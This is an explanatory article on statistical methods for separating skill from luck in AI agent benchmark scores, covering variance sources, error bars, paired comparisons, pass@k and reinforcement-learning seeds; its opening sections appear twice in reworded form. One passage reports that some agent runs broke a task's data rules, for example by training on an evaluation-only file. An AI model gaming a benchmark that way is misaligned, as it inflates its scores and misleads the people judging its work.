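# Separating skill from luck when scoring AI agents in stochastic environments

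## What skill and luck mean in an agent's score

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal, for example by playing cards, fixing software, trading shares or forecasting events. Most agents today are built around a large language model. "Agent" here means the whole system under test: the model, its prompts and tools, the code that controls it and the resources it may use. Many test environments are stochastic, so the same action can lead to different results. A score from such an environment reflects both the quality of the agent's decisions and its luck.

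Suppose two agents each play 100 independent rounds of the same game of chance. Agent A wins a round with probability 0.55 and agent B with probability 0.50. A finishes five wins ahead on average, but B finishes ahead in about 22% of such contests, and another 4% end in a tie. Someone who sees only one result, such as 53 wins for B and 51 for A, will rank the worse agent first. If each agent plays 1,000 rounds, B finishes ahead only about 1% of the time.

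### Skill needs a stated distribution

An agent's skill is its expected score under a stated distribution of tasks, chance events and opponents. This is the average its score would approach over endlessly many runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task, game, question set or trading period. If X is the observed score and S is the skill, then S = E[X] and luck is the difference, X − S. Luck can be good or bad in any one run, but it averages zero.

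An agent's expected score is defined only for a given distribution of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on one task with probability 0.2 and on another with probability 0.8. If the first task comes up 75% of the time, the agent's expected score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two tasks come up equally often, its expected score is 0.50, even though it makes decisions exactly as before.

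An agent's rank also depends on the unit of scoring. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that play a card game with hidden hands, ranked 50 agents by games won and again by matches won, and 23 of them moved two or more places. The two rankings measure different things, so these moves don't mean that one ranking reflects skill and the other luck.

### Where the randomness comes in

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. Chance can affect the score through each of these, as well as through the agent's training and its opponents.

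An agent's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be sampled, so luck affects it even if the agent always gives the same answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two models that answer the same 100 true/false questions, where the first gets 50 right and the second gets 52. Even if both models would repeat every answer exactly, this lead is weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions from the same source could easily have favoured the first.

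The most familiar kind of luck comes from chance events in the environment. The video game *Slay the Spire* generates its map, enemies and card offers at random. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game, gives every agent the same map and offers by fixing the seed, the number that determines what a random generator produces. But the score then measures play on only one map, and an agent whose style happens to suit that map keeps its advantage no matter how many times it plays.

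The agent's own sampling also adds randomness. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token (a word or part of one), and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, identical prompts can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because a busy server handles more requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. Once the engineers made the calculation independent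 of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. An agent acts on its own earlier output, so small differences can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that coding agents' scores also vary between identical runs at temperature 0.

Luck in training also affects an agent's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the examples. The variance between the resulting models was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. This ratio is not fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which used older and smaller models, found that initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data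 did.

The choice of opponents can change an agent's score a lot or very little, depending on the game. *SocialGym* (2026), which sets language models against each other in social games, rates them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. The paper also recalculates each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, which changes the predicted win rate between two equal models by about one percentage point. The shift could be far larger in a game where one style beats a second and loses to a third.

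The last source of luck is the grader, which is often another language model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran one such judge ten times over the same answers, with its version fixed and its temperature at 0. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, about 5% of its verdicts flipped between runs, and on the items where the verdict changed at all, the rate was around 40%. The flips largely cancelled out, so the set of top models was the same in all ten runs, whatever the cutoff.

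### What counts as luck depends on the question

A buyer choosing between two finished models has no reason to treat the training seed as luck, because its effects are already in the weights the buyer gets. A researcher asking which of two training algorithms is better should treat a good seed as luck and average it out, because the next person to use the algorithm will draw another seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting when comparing the best models that two designs can produce. If the aim is to compare the designs as families, it recommends varying all the settings, since varying the seed alone gives a small and biased slice of each family.

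The same goes for the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. If a model works especially well with a particular scaffold, that fit is a real advantage for someone deploying the pair, but it distorts a ranking of models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated score reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences, on 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves on the same data. A leaderboard can therefore be a very good guide to which system to buy even when it is a poor guide to which model is best.

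The question comes up most often with tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. I think most people who quote a benchmark score want generalized accuracy, since few users will ever ask the exact questions in the benchmark.

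## What skill and luck mean in an agent's score

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as playing cards, fixing software, trading shares or forecasting events. "Agent" here means the whole system under test: the model, its prompts and tools, the code that controls it and the resources it may use. Many test environments are stochastic, so the same action can lead to different results. An agent's score in such an environment depends on both the quality of its decisions and luck.

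Suppose two agents each play 100 independent rounds of the same game of chance. Agent A wins a round with probability 0.55 and agent B with probability 0.50. A finishes five wins ahead on average, but B finishes ahead in about 22% of such contests, and another 4% are ties. Someone who sees only one contest, in which B wins 53 rounds and A wins 51, will rank the worse agent first. If each agent plays 1,000 rounds, B finishes ahead only about 1% of the time.

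### Skill needs a stated distribution

An agent's skill is its expected score under a stated distribution of tasks, chance events and opponents. This is the average its score would approach over endlessly many runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task, game, question set or trading period. If X is the observed score, skill is S = E[X] and luck is the remainder, X − S. Luck defined this way averages zero, but it can raise or lower the score in any one run.

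An agent's expected score is defined only for a given distribution of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds on one task with probability 0.2 and on another with probability 0.8. If the first task comes up 75% of the time, the agent's expected score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two tasks come up equally often, its expected score is 0.50, even though the way it makes decisions hasn't changed.

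An agent's rank can also depend on whether it is scored by games or by matches. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that play a card game with hidden information, ranked 50 agents by games won and again by matches won, and 23 of them moved two or more places. The two rankings measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean that luck distorted one.

### Where the randomness comes in

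*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) expresses a score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. Chance can enter through each of these, and through the agent's training and its opponents.

An agent's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be sampled, even if the agent always responds to a given task in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer the same 100 true/false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models would repeat every answer exactly, the two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions from the same source could easily have favoured the first.

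The most familiar kind of luck comes from chance events in the environment. The video game *Slay the Spire* generates its map, enemies and card offers at random. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game, fixes the seed (the number that determines what a random generator produces) so that every agent gets the same map and card offers. But the score then measures play on only one map, and an agent whose style happens to suit that map keeps the advantage however often it plays.

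The agent's own sampling also adds randomness. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token (a word or part of one), and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, identical prompts can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server handles more requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. Once the engineers made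 the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. Small differences can grow when an agent acts on its own earlier output, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' scores also vary between identical runs at temperature 0.

Training adds luck before the test begins. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model several times with the same data and recipe, changing only the seed, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the examples. The variance between the resulting models was roughly twice the sampling variance that an ordinary error bar covers. That ratio will not hold everywhere. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied older, smaller models and found that initial weights generally caused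 less than half as much variance as resampling the data did.

The choice of opponents can change an agent's rating a great deal or hardly at all. *SocialGym* (2026) has language models play social games against each other and rates them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. It also recalculated each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, which changes the predicted win rate between equal players by about one percentage point. The shift could be far larger in a game where one style beats a second but loses to a third.

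The last source of luck is the grader, which is often another language model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran one such judge ten times on the same answers, with its version fixed and its temperature at 0. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, about 5% of its verdicts flipped between runs, and the rate was around 40% on the items where the verdict changed at all. The flips largely cancelled out, and the set of top models was the same in all ten runs, regardless of how many places were counted.

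### What counts as luck depends on the question

A buyer choosing between two finished models has no reason to treat the training seed as luck, because the seed's effects are already in the weights the buyer gets. For a researcher asking which of two training algorithms is better, a good seed is luck and should be averaged out, because the next person to use the algorithm will draw another seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting when comparing the best models that two designs can produce. To compare the designs as families, it recommends varying all the settings, since varying the seed alone gives a small and biased sample of each family.

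The same goes for the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. If a model happens to work well with a particular scaffold, that fit is a real advantage for someone deploying the two together, but it distorts a ranking of models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated score reliability, the share of the variance between observed scores that reflects real differences, across 22 agent benchmarks. It ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. So a leaderboard that is very good for choosing which system to buy can still be a poor guide to which model is best.

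This issue arises most often with tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a benchmark score presumably want to know generalized accuracy, since few users will ever ask the benchmark's own questions.

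### How large the luck is

A coin is enough to show the arithmetic. Toss a fair one 100 times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mean is the sum divided by 100. The variance is the average squared distance of a single result from the true mean, and for a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise it equals p(1 − p), here 0.25. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n results and the true mean:

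SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/100) = 0.05

So 100 tosses give 50 heads, give or take 5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed average to 1.96 above it. For 50 heads in 100 tosses, that is about 40% to 60%. If you repeated the experiment many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the *Alpha-Kitten* study, each agent played 200 games against each of two language models, which gives a margin of about ±4 points at win rates near 90%. The top four agents are therefore tied, but the gap between the best (92.8%) and the worst (82.5%) is clear.

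The formula assumes that results are independent and that the sample is large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that when benchmark questions come in related groups, the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that with fewer than a few hundred data points, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

When two agents play separate rounds, the variance of the difference between their average scores is the sum of the variances of those averages. With 100 rounds each, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.07, so an observed gap has to reach roughly 14 points before the interval excludes zero. The true gap is 5 points, and the probability that the test detects a real difference of that size, called its statistical power, is about 11%. To reach 80%, a common target, each agent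 would have to play about 1,560 rounds. Much of the work on removing luck is meant to achieve the same power with fewer rounds.

Extra runs also help less than they seem to when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average score is

(τ² + w/N)/M

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run on a fixed task. In their two-task example τ² is 0.0675 and w is 0.16. With 100 tasks drawn from that mix and one run of each, the standard error is 4.8 points. Ten runs of each bring it down to 2.9. A million runs of each would leave it at 2.6, because the remaining luck lies in which tasks came up. An evaluator who cares only about those 100 tasks can drop the τ² term, and then repetition shrinks the error toward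 zero.

### Errors that more data will not remove

Bias is the difference between a measurement's average result and the quantity one wants to measure. Averaging over more tasks reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove bias. Suppose an agent truly solves half its tasks, and its grader passes 10% of the failures and rejects 2% of the successes. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 54%. With 100 tasks, the confidence interval is about 54 ± 10, which usually contains the true value of 50. With 10,000 tasks, it narrows to about 54 ± 1 and excludes 50, so the extra data makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong score.

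AI graders do make such errors, including false passes, false failures and a preference for answers in a certain position (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the effect on error bars using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. The remedy is to vary the source of the error, in this case by using several judges. Collecting more verdicts from one judge doesn't remove its bias, but the biases of several judges partly cancel unless all the judges share them. In Ayyagari's results, switching from the Gemini judge to either of two Claude Sonnet judges reversed the order of 18 to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard.

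Leaked answers are a worse problem because averaging over more runs doesn't remove the error. If test questions are in a model's training data, its score is too high in every run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026 that NIST's response is a testing program whose data developers never see. An unrepresentative choice of tasks also skews the score in every run. In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, the former particle physicist Seryakov argues that there is no universal fix for such errors and that researchers have to test their assumptions one at a time.

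### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

A score can also measure how well an agent chose, rather than the outcome. Suppose an agent bets one unit at even money that a coin will land heads, which it does 60% of the time, and loses. The outcome is −1, but the bet had an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. An evaluator who knows the coin's odds can give the decision that score after a single toss. An evaluator who doesn't know them has to estimate the value of the bet from the agent's winnings. After 100 such bets, the average winnings still have a margin of error of about ±0.19, which is barely small enough to distinguish a good bettor from one who breaks even.

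Poker has the same structure, but the arithmetic is harder. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds the six and five of hearts. The first three shared cards include two sixes. Bob wins nine small bets (the game's basic wager) with three sixes, but the researchers judge that Alice outplayed him because she had the large advantage before those cards came and, at the end, lost one big bet less than a typical player would have. A fair judgement has to rest on what the player could know. Comparing Alice's play with what she would have done if she had seen Bob's cards gives a biased measure, because anyone does better on average when they can see the other hand.

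The methods for reducing luck differ in how much they require the evaluator to know:

- Averaging over more runs requires no model of the environment, only independent repeats and the money to pay for them.
- Giving both agents the same deals requires control over the deal but no probabilities. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that it removes only the luck of the starting position, and in poker more cards arrive later.
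- Subtracting the effect of chance events requires their true probabilities, which the rules of a card game supply. It also uses a guess at how good each position is. A poor guess removes less of the luck but leaves the result right on average. Wrong probabilities can bias it.
- Scoring each decision by its regret, the expected value it gave up compared with an optimal policy, requires the most, since the evaluator must put a value on actions the agent never took.

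Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything that might happen in a coding agent's run, so evaluators separate skill from luck mainly by repeating the run. A trading agent is harder to judge because the probabilities are also unknown and no one can rerun the same year in the market.

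## Repeating runs and comparing two agents

Many agent tests score each run as a success or a failure and report the share of successes. An evaluator can compare two agents on such a test as follows:

1. Choose n tasks that represent the work of interest. Fix n and the number of runs before starting, because stopping when one agent happens to be ahead produces false positives.
2. Run each agent K times on every task, from a clean environment each time.
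3. Average each agent's K results on each task, then subtract one agent's average from the other's.
4. Group related tasks, such as bugs from the same code repository, and calculate the standard error from the groups.
5. Report the mean difference with a 95% interval, and state n, K and the number of groups.

### More runs or more tasks

The variance formula from the previous section follows in two steps. If an agent attempts a task K times, its share of successes has variance p(1 − p)/K, which averages w/K over all tasks (w is the within-task variance). Drawing the task at random adds τ², the between-task variance, and averaging over n independent tasks divides the sum by n:

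variance of the mean = τ²/n + w/(nK)

When every result is 0 or 1, τ² and w add up to P(1 − P), where P is the overall success rate.

Suppose an agent solves 78% of 500 tasks and w is 0.1125. The total variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so τ² is 0.1716 − 0.1125 = 0.0591. If the evaluator repeats the whole benchmark, the score will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.1125/500), or 1.5 points. The standard error for the wider set of tasks is 1.85 points with one run per task and 1.28 with five, which takes 2,500 runs. Adding more runs per task can't reduce it below 1.09. Using the same 2,500 runs on 2,500 different tasks would reduce it to 0.83.

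A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, for a total of 60,000 attempts at an issue. The standard deviation of a combination's benchmark score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a team that ran the benchmark once could have reported a score anywhere between the two.

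The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. On one task, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. Then one proposed searching for a piece of code, and the other proposed checking the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Lowering the temperature to reduce run noise can turn it into task noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The run noise disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself.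 In the SWE-bench study, one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while its standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, ran one agent three times on its 26 tasks. If those tasks are held fixed, which drops the τ² term, the 95% interval for the agent's score is 0.305 to 0.326. The interval is narrow because it leaves out the luck in which tasks were picked. To support claims about engineering design in general, the benchmark also resampled the tasks.

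The estimate of w is the variance of each task's K results (dividing by K − 1), averaged over the tasks. The estimate of τ² is the variance of the task averages minus w/K. Many evaluators instead estimate run noise from the standard deviation of the K overall scores, which wastes most of the data. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate.

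The split between τ² and w differs a lot from test to test. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them for an agent running the model Sonnet on 87 tasks. Repeating those tasks indefinitely would cut that agent's standard error by only 12%.

Run noise comes mostly from tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. If the agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of a single run's result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when success or failure is certain. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

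### Related tasks count for less

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws. Bugs from one repository are not, because an agent that copes well with one of them will probably cope well with the others. The clustered standard error allows for this. If s is the score on a task and s̄ the overall mean, then

SE = (1/n) √[sum over groups of (sum of s − s̄ within the group)²]

The deviations within a group are added before squaring. If the tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations tend to have the same sign, and the standard error grows. If the tasks are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Suppose the 500 tasks come in 50 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between scores in the same group. The variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the single-run standard error rises from 1.85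 to 2.55 points.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. An evaluator who treats five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 independent results will calculate a standard error of 0.83 points instead of the correct 1.28. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, provides clustered standard errors for this reason, along with power calculations and corrections for comparing many models at once.

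### Pairing the results

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can analyze the difference between their scores on each task. This removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks, because a hard task usually lowers both scores.

With one run per agent, the difference between two agents' scores on a task is +1, 0 or −1, and only tasks where they disagree add to the variance. If they disagree on a share q of n tasks and the overall gap is d, the standard error of the gap is √((q − d²)/n). With 500 tasks and 10% disagreement, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

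Suppose agent A succeeds on 34 of those 50 disputed tasks and B on 16. A leads by 18 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points, and the paired 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.4. If A's success rate is 78%, an unpaired comparison of the same scores has a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval from −1.7 to 8.9. Only the paired interval excludes zero, and computing it requires no extra runs.

However, 10% disagreement requires fairly steady agents. Two runs of the same agent disagree on an average of 2w of the tasks, which is 22.5% for the agent in the earlier example. To remove that noise, the evaluator has to average several runs before subtracting. The standard error of the paired difference is then

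√[(ω² + w₁/K + w₂/K)/n]

where w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' within-task variances and ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the true gap between their success probabilities. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for two agents like the one above, with 500 tasks. It assumes that ω² is 0.02, which means that the agents' chances on a given task typically differ by about 14 points in one direction or the other.

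| Runs per task | One agent's score | Unpaired difference | Paired difference | Gap the paired test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.62 | 2.21 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.14 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

Repeating runs can reduce the standard error of a single agent's score by at most 41%, but it can reduce the standard error of the paired difference between two agents by 71%. Extra runs therefore help much more when comparing two agents than when measuring one.

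Real models behave similarly. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeds task noise once the results are paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need a gap of 11 points for significance in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging over runs, they need only 2 to 4. At low temperatures, task noise is sometimes larger than run noise. For evaluators with only one run per task, Wang suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score.

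### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a true gap 80% of the time with a 95% interval, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the interval to exclude zero and another 0.84 for the 80%. The number of tasks needed is therefore

n = 7.85 × (ω² + w₁/K + w₂/K)/d²

For single runs of two agents that disagree on 10% of tasks, the bracket is about 0.10. Detecting a 4-point gap then takes about 490 tasks, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,960. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a similar example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and it suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

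If the tasks are fixed, the evaluator can solve for the number of runs instead. Detecting a gap of d points takes about 16σ²/d² runs per agent, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they support claims only about those 500 tasks. For the two agents in the table, showing a 2-point gap on the wider set of tasks would take about 41 runs each, and no number of runs would reliably show a 1-point gap.

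An evaluator who only wants to know which agent would win on the full benchmark can sometimes run part of it. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how small that part could be. The subset had to cover every task group, give the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time in either direction, and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. Meeting these criteria took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, but 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Such a subset only reproduces the full benchmark's verdict, which may itself be partly due to luck.

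### How often a few runs give the wrong order

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies run noise on a single task. The agent receives a working program that predicts flight delays and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The researchers combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times.

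Among the runs that followed the task's rules, a single agent's scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst agents' averages differed by only 0.0095. When the researchers compared pairs of agents that shared a model, with three runs of each agent, the weaker one scored higher in 28 to 44% of all possible draws. Switching the three scaffolds to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, a difference that takes about 21 runs of each model to detect. Distinguishing the best scaffold from the worst on the same model takes 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data. The study also used only one task, so its results can't show which agent is better at other work.

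The seven highest scores in this study all came from runs that broke the task's data rules, so they were not luck either. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. More runs would not have fixed this, so the researchers checked the code of every run.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often single runs misrank models. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Mehta then picked one of the ten runs at random for every question and model, ranked the models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs.

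The models' average scores were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%, which form two close pairs almost six points apart. Most of the misrankings were probably swaps within a pair. The 29.3% also excludes task luck, since every run used the same questions. With 200 questions and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of a single-run score is about 2.8 points, so even the ten-run order of the top two could change with new questions.

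In other tests, the noise is small compared with the gaps between models. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 258 tasks that involve reading images and operating apps. They repeated the full test three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, with no change in rank. Both models had scored 41.5%, and the nearest other models were more than five points away, so noise of that size was unlikely to move either model past one of the others. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, though. For one model, rerunning just the AI judge on the same transcripts gave a larger standard deviation (0.79 points) than repeating the whole test. The benchmark's top two models scored 48.8% and 48.1%, a gap too small to show which is better.

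*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times each. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, but two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order between any two rounds, always among close neighbours. So a few runs can be enough to identify a clear winner even when they can't order the middle of the ranking.

### pass@k and pass^k

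Some benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. If an agent succeeds c times in K runs, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 6 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87 and pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

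Neither pass@k nor pass^k corrects for luck, because each measures something different from the plain success rate. Suppose agent X solves every task with probability 0.5, while agent Y always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both succeed 50% of the time. On pass@5, X scores 97% and Y 50%, but on pass^5, X scores 3% and Y still scores 50%. More data would not make these rankings agree. pass@k suits a user who can retry and recognise a good result, and pass^k suits one who needs the agent to work every time.

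Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely in practice. In the SWE-bench study, one agent had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that at large k, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving, so it is a poor measure of how reliably the agent works.

Both measures also have sampling error. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that pass@k gives unstable rankings when k is close to the number of runs. If k equals the number of runs, each task scores either 0 or 1, and one lucky run can decide which. The paper also says that the variance of pass@k has no exact formula, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one for each measure, so benchmarks can report either measure with error bars.

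### Shortcuts for rare successes

Measuring a low success rate takes many runs. An agent that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of its first 100 about 90% of the time. If an agent never succeeds, the evaluator needs about 3,000 failures to conclude with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 1 in 1,000. This matters most in safety testing, where even a rare success at a dangerous task can be important.

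The milestone method splits a task into stages. The evaluator sets up the environment as it would look at the start of each stage, runs the agent several times from there and multiplies the stage success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues used it in 2024 to test whether AI models could spread and sustain themselves. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage. The method put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. The same kind of calculation for 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of only about 1 in 12. Most of the extra precision therefore comes from assuming that the stage success rates can be multiplied and that the prepared states resemble those an agent would reach by itself.

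In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes N actions at a time and a human expert picks the best. The evaluator then scales the success rate down to correct for the expert's help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* compared both methods with plain repetition and found that they reduce variance but add bias. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and by more, because its scaling factor is flawed. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look incapable of something it can do.

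## Random seeds in reinforcement learning benchmarks

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. Researchers mostly want to compare training algorithms rather than finished agents. For that comparison, an algorithm's skill is the average score of all the agents it might produce. Each training run starts from its own seed and produces only one of those agents.

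Seeds matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where every run trains on the same examples. A reinforcement learner collects its own data. Its random initial weights determine its first actions, it explores by taking some actions at random, and the rewards it finds shape what it tries next. An agent that stumbles on a reward early gets more practice at earning it, while one that doesn't may keep repeating poor actions and never find it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO, a widely used algorithm, 100 times on the task of swinging a simulated pendulum upright, and about 30% of the runs failed. In their supervised learning tests, the scores of the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the scoring range.

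The evidence about an algorithm therefore comes in training runs, not in episodes (single plays of the task). Suppose an evaluator trains N agents and tests each on E episodes. If σ² is the variance between the agents' true averages and v the variance of one agent's episodes, then

variance of the mean = σ²/N + v/(NE)

The earlier formula for tasks and repeats applies here, with training runs in place of tasks. Suppose σ, the standard deviation of mean scores across training runs, is 20 points, and √v, the standard deviation across one agent's episodes, is 30. Five agents with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 9.0 points, but an evaluator who treats the 500 episodes as independent will report 1.6. Ten agents with ten episodes each give 7.0.

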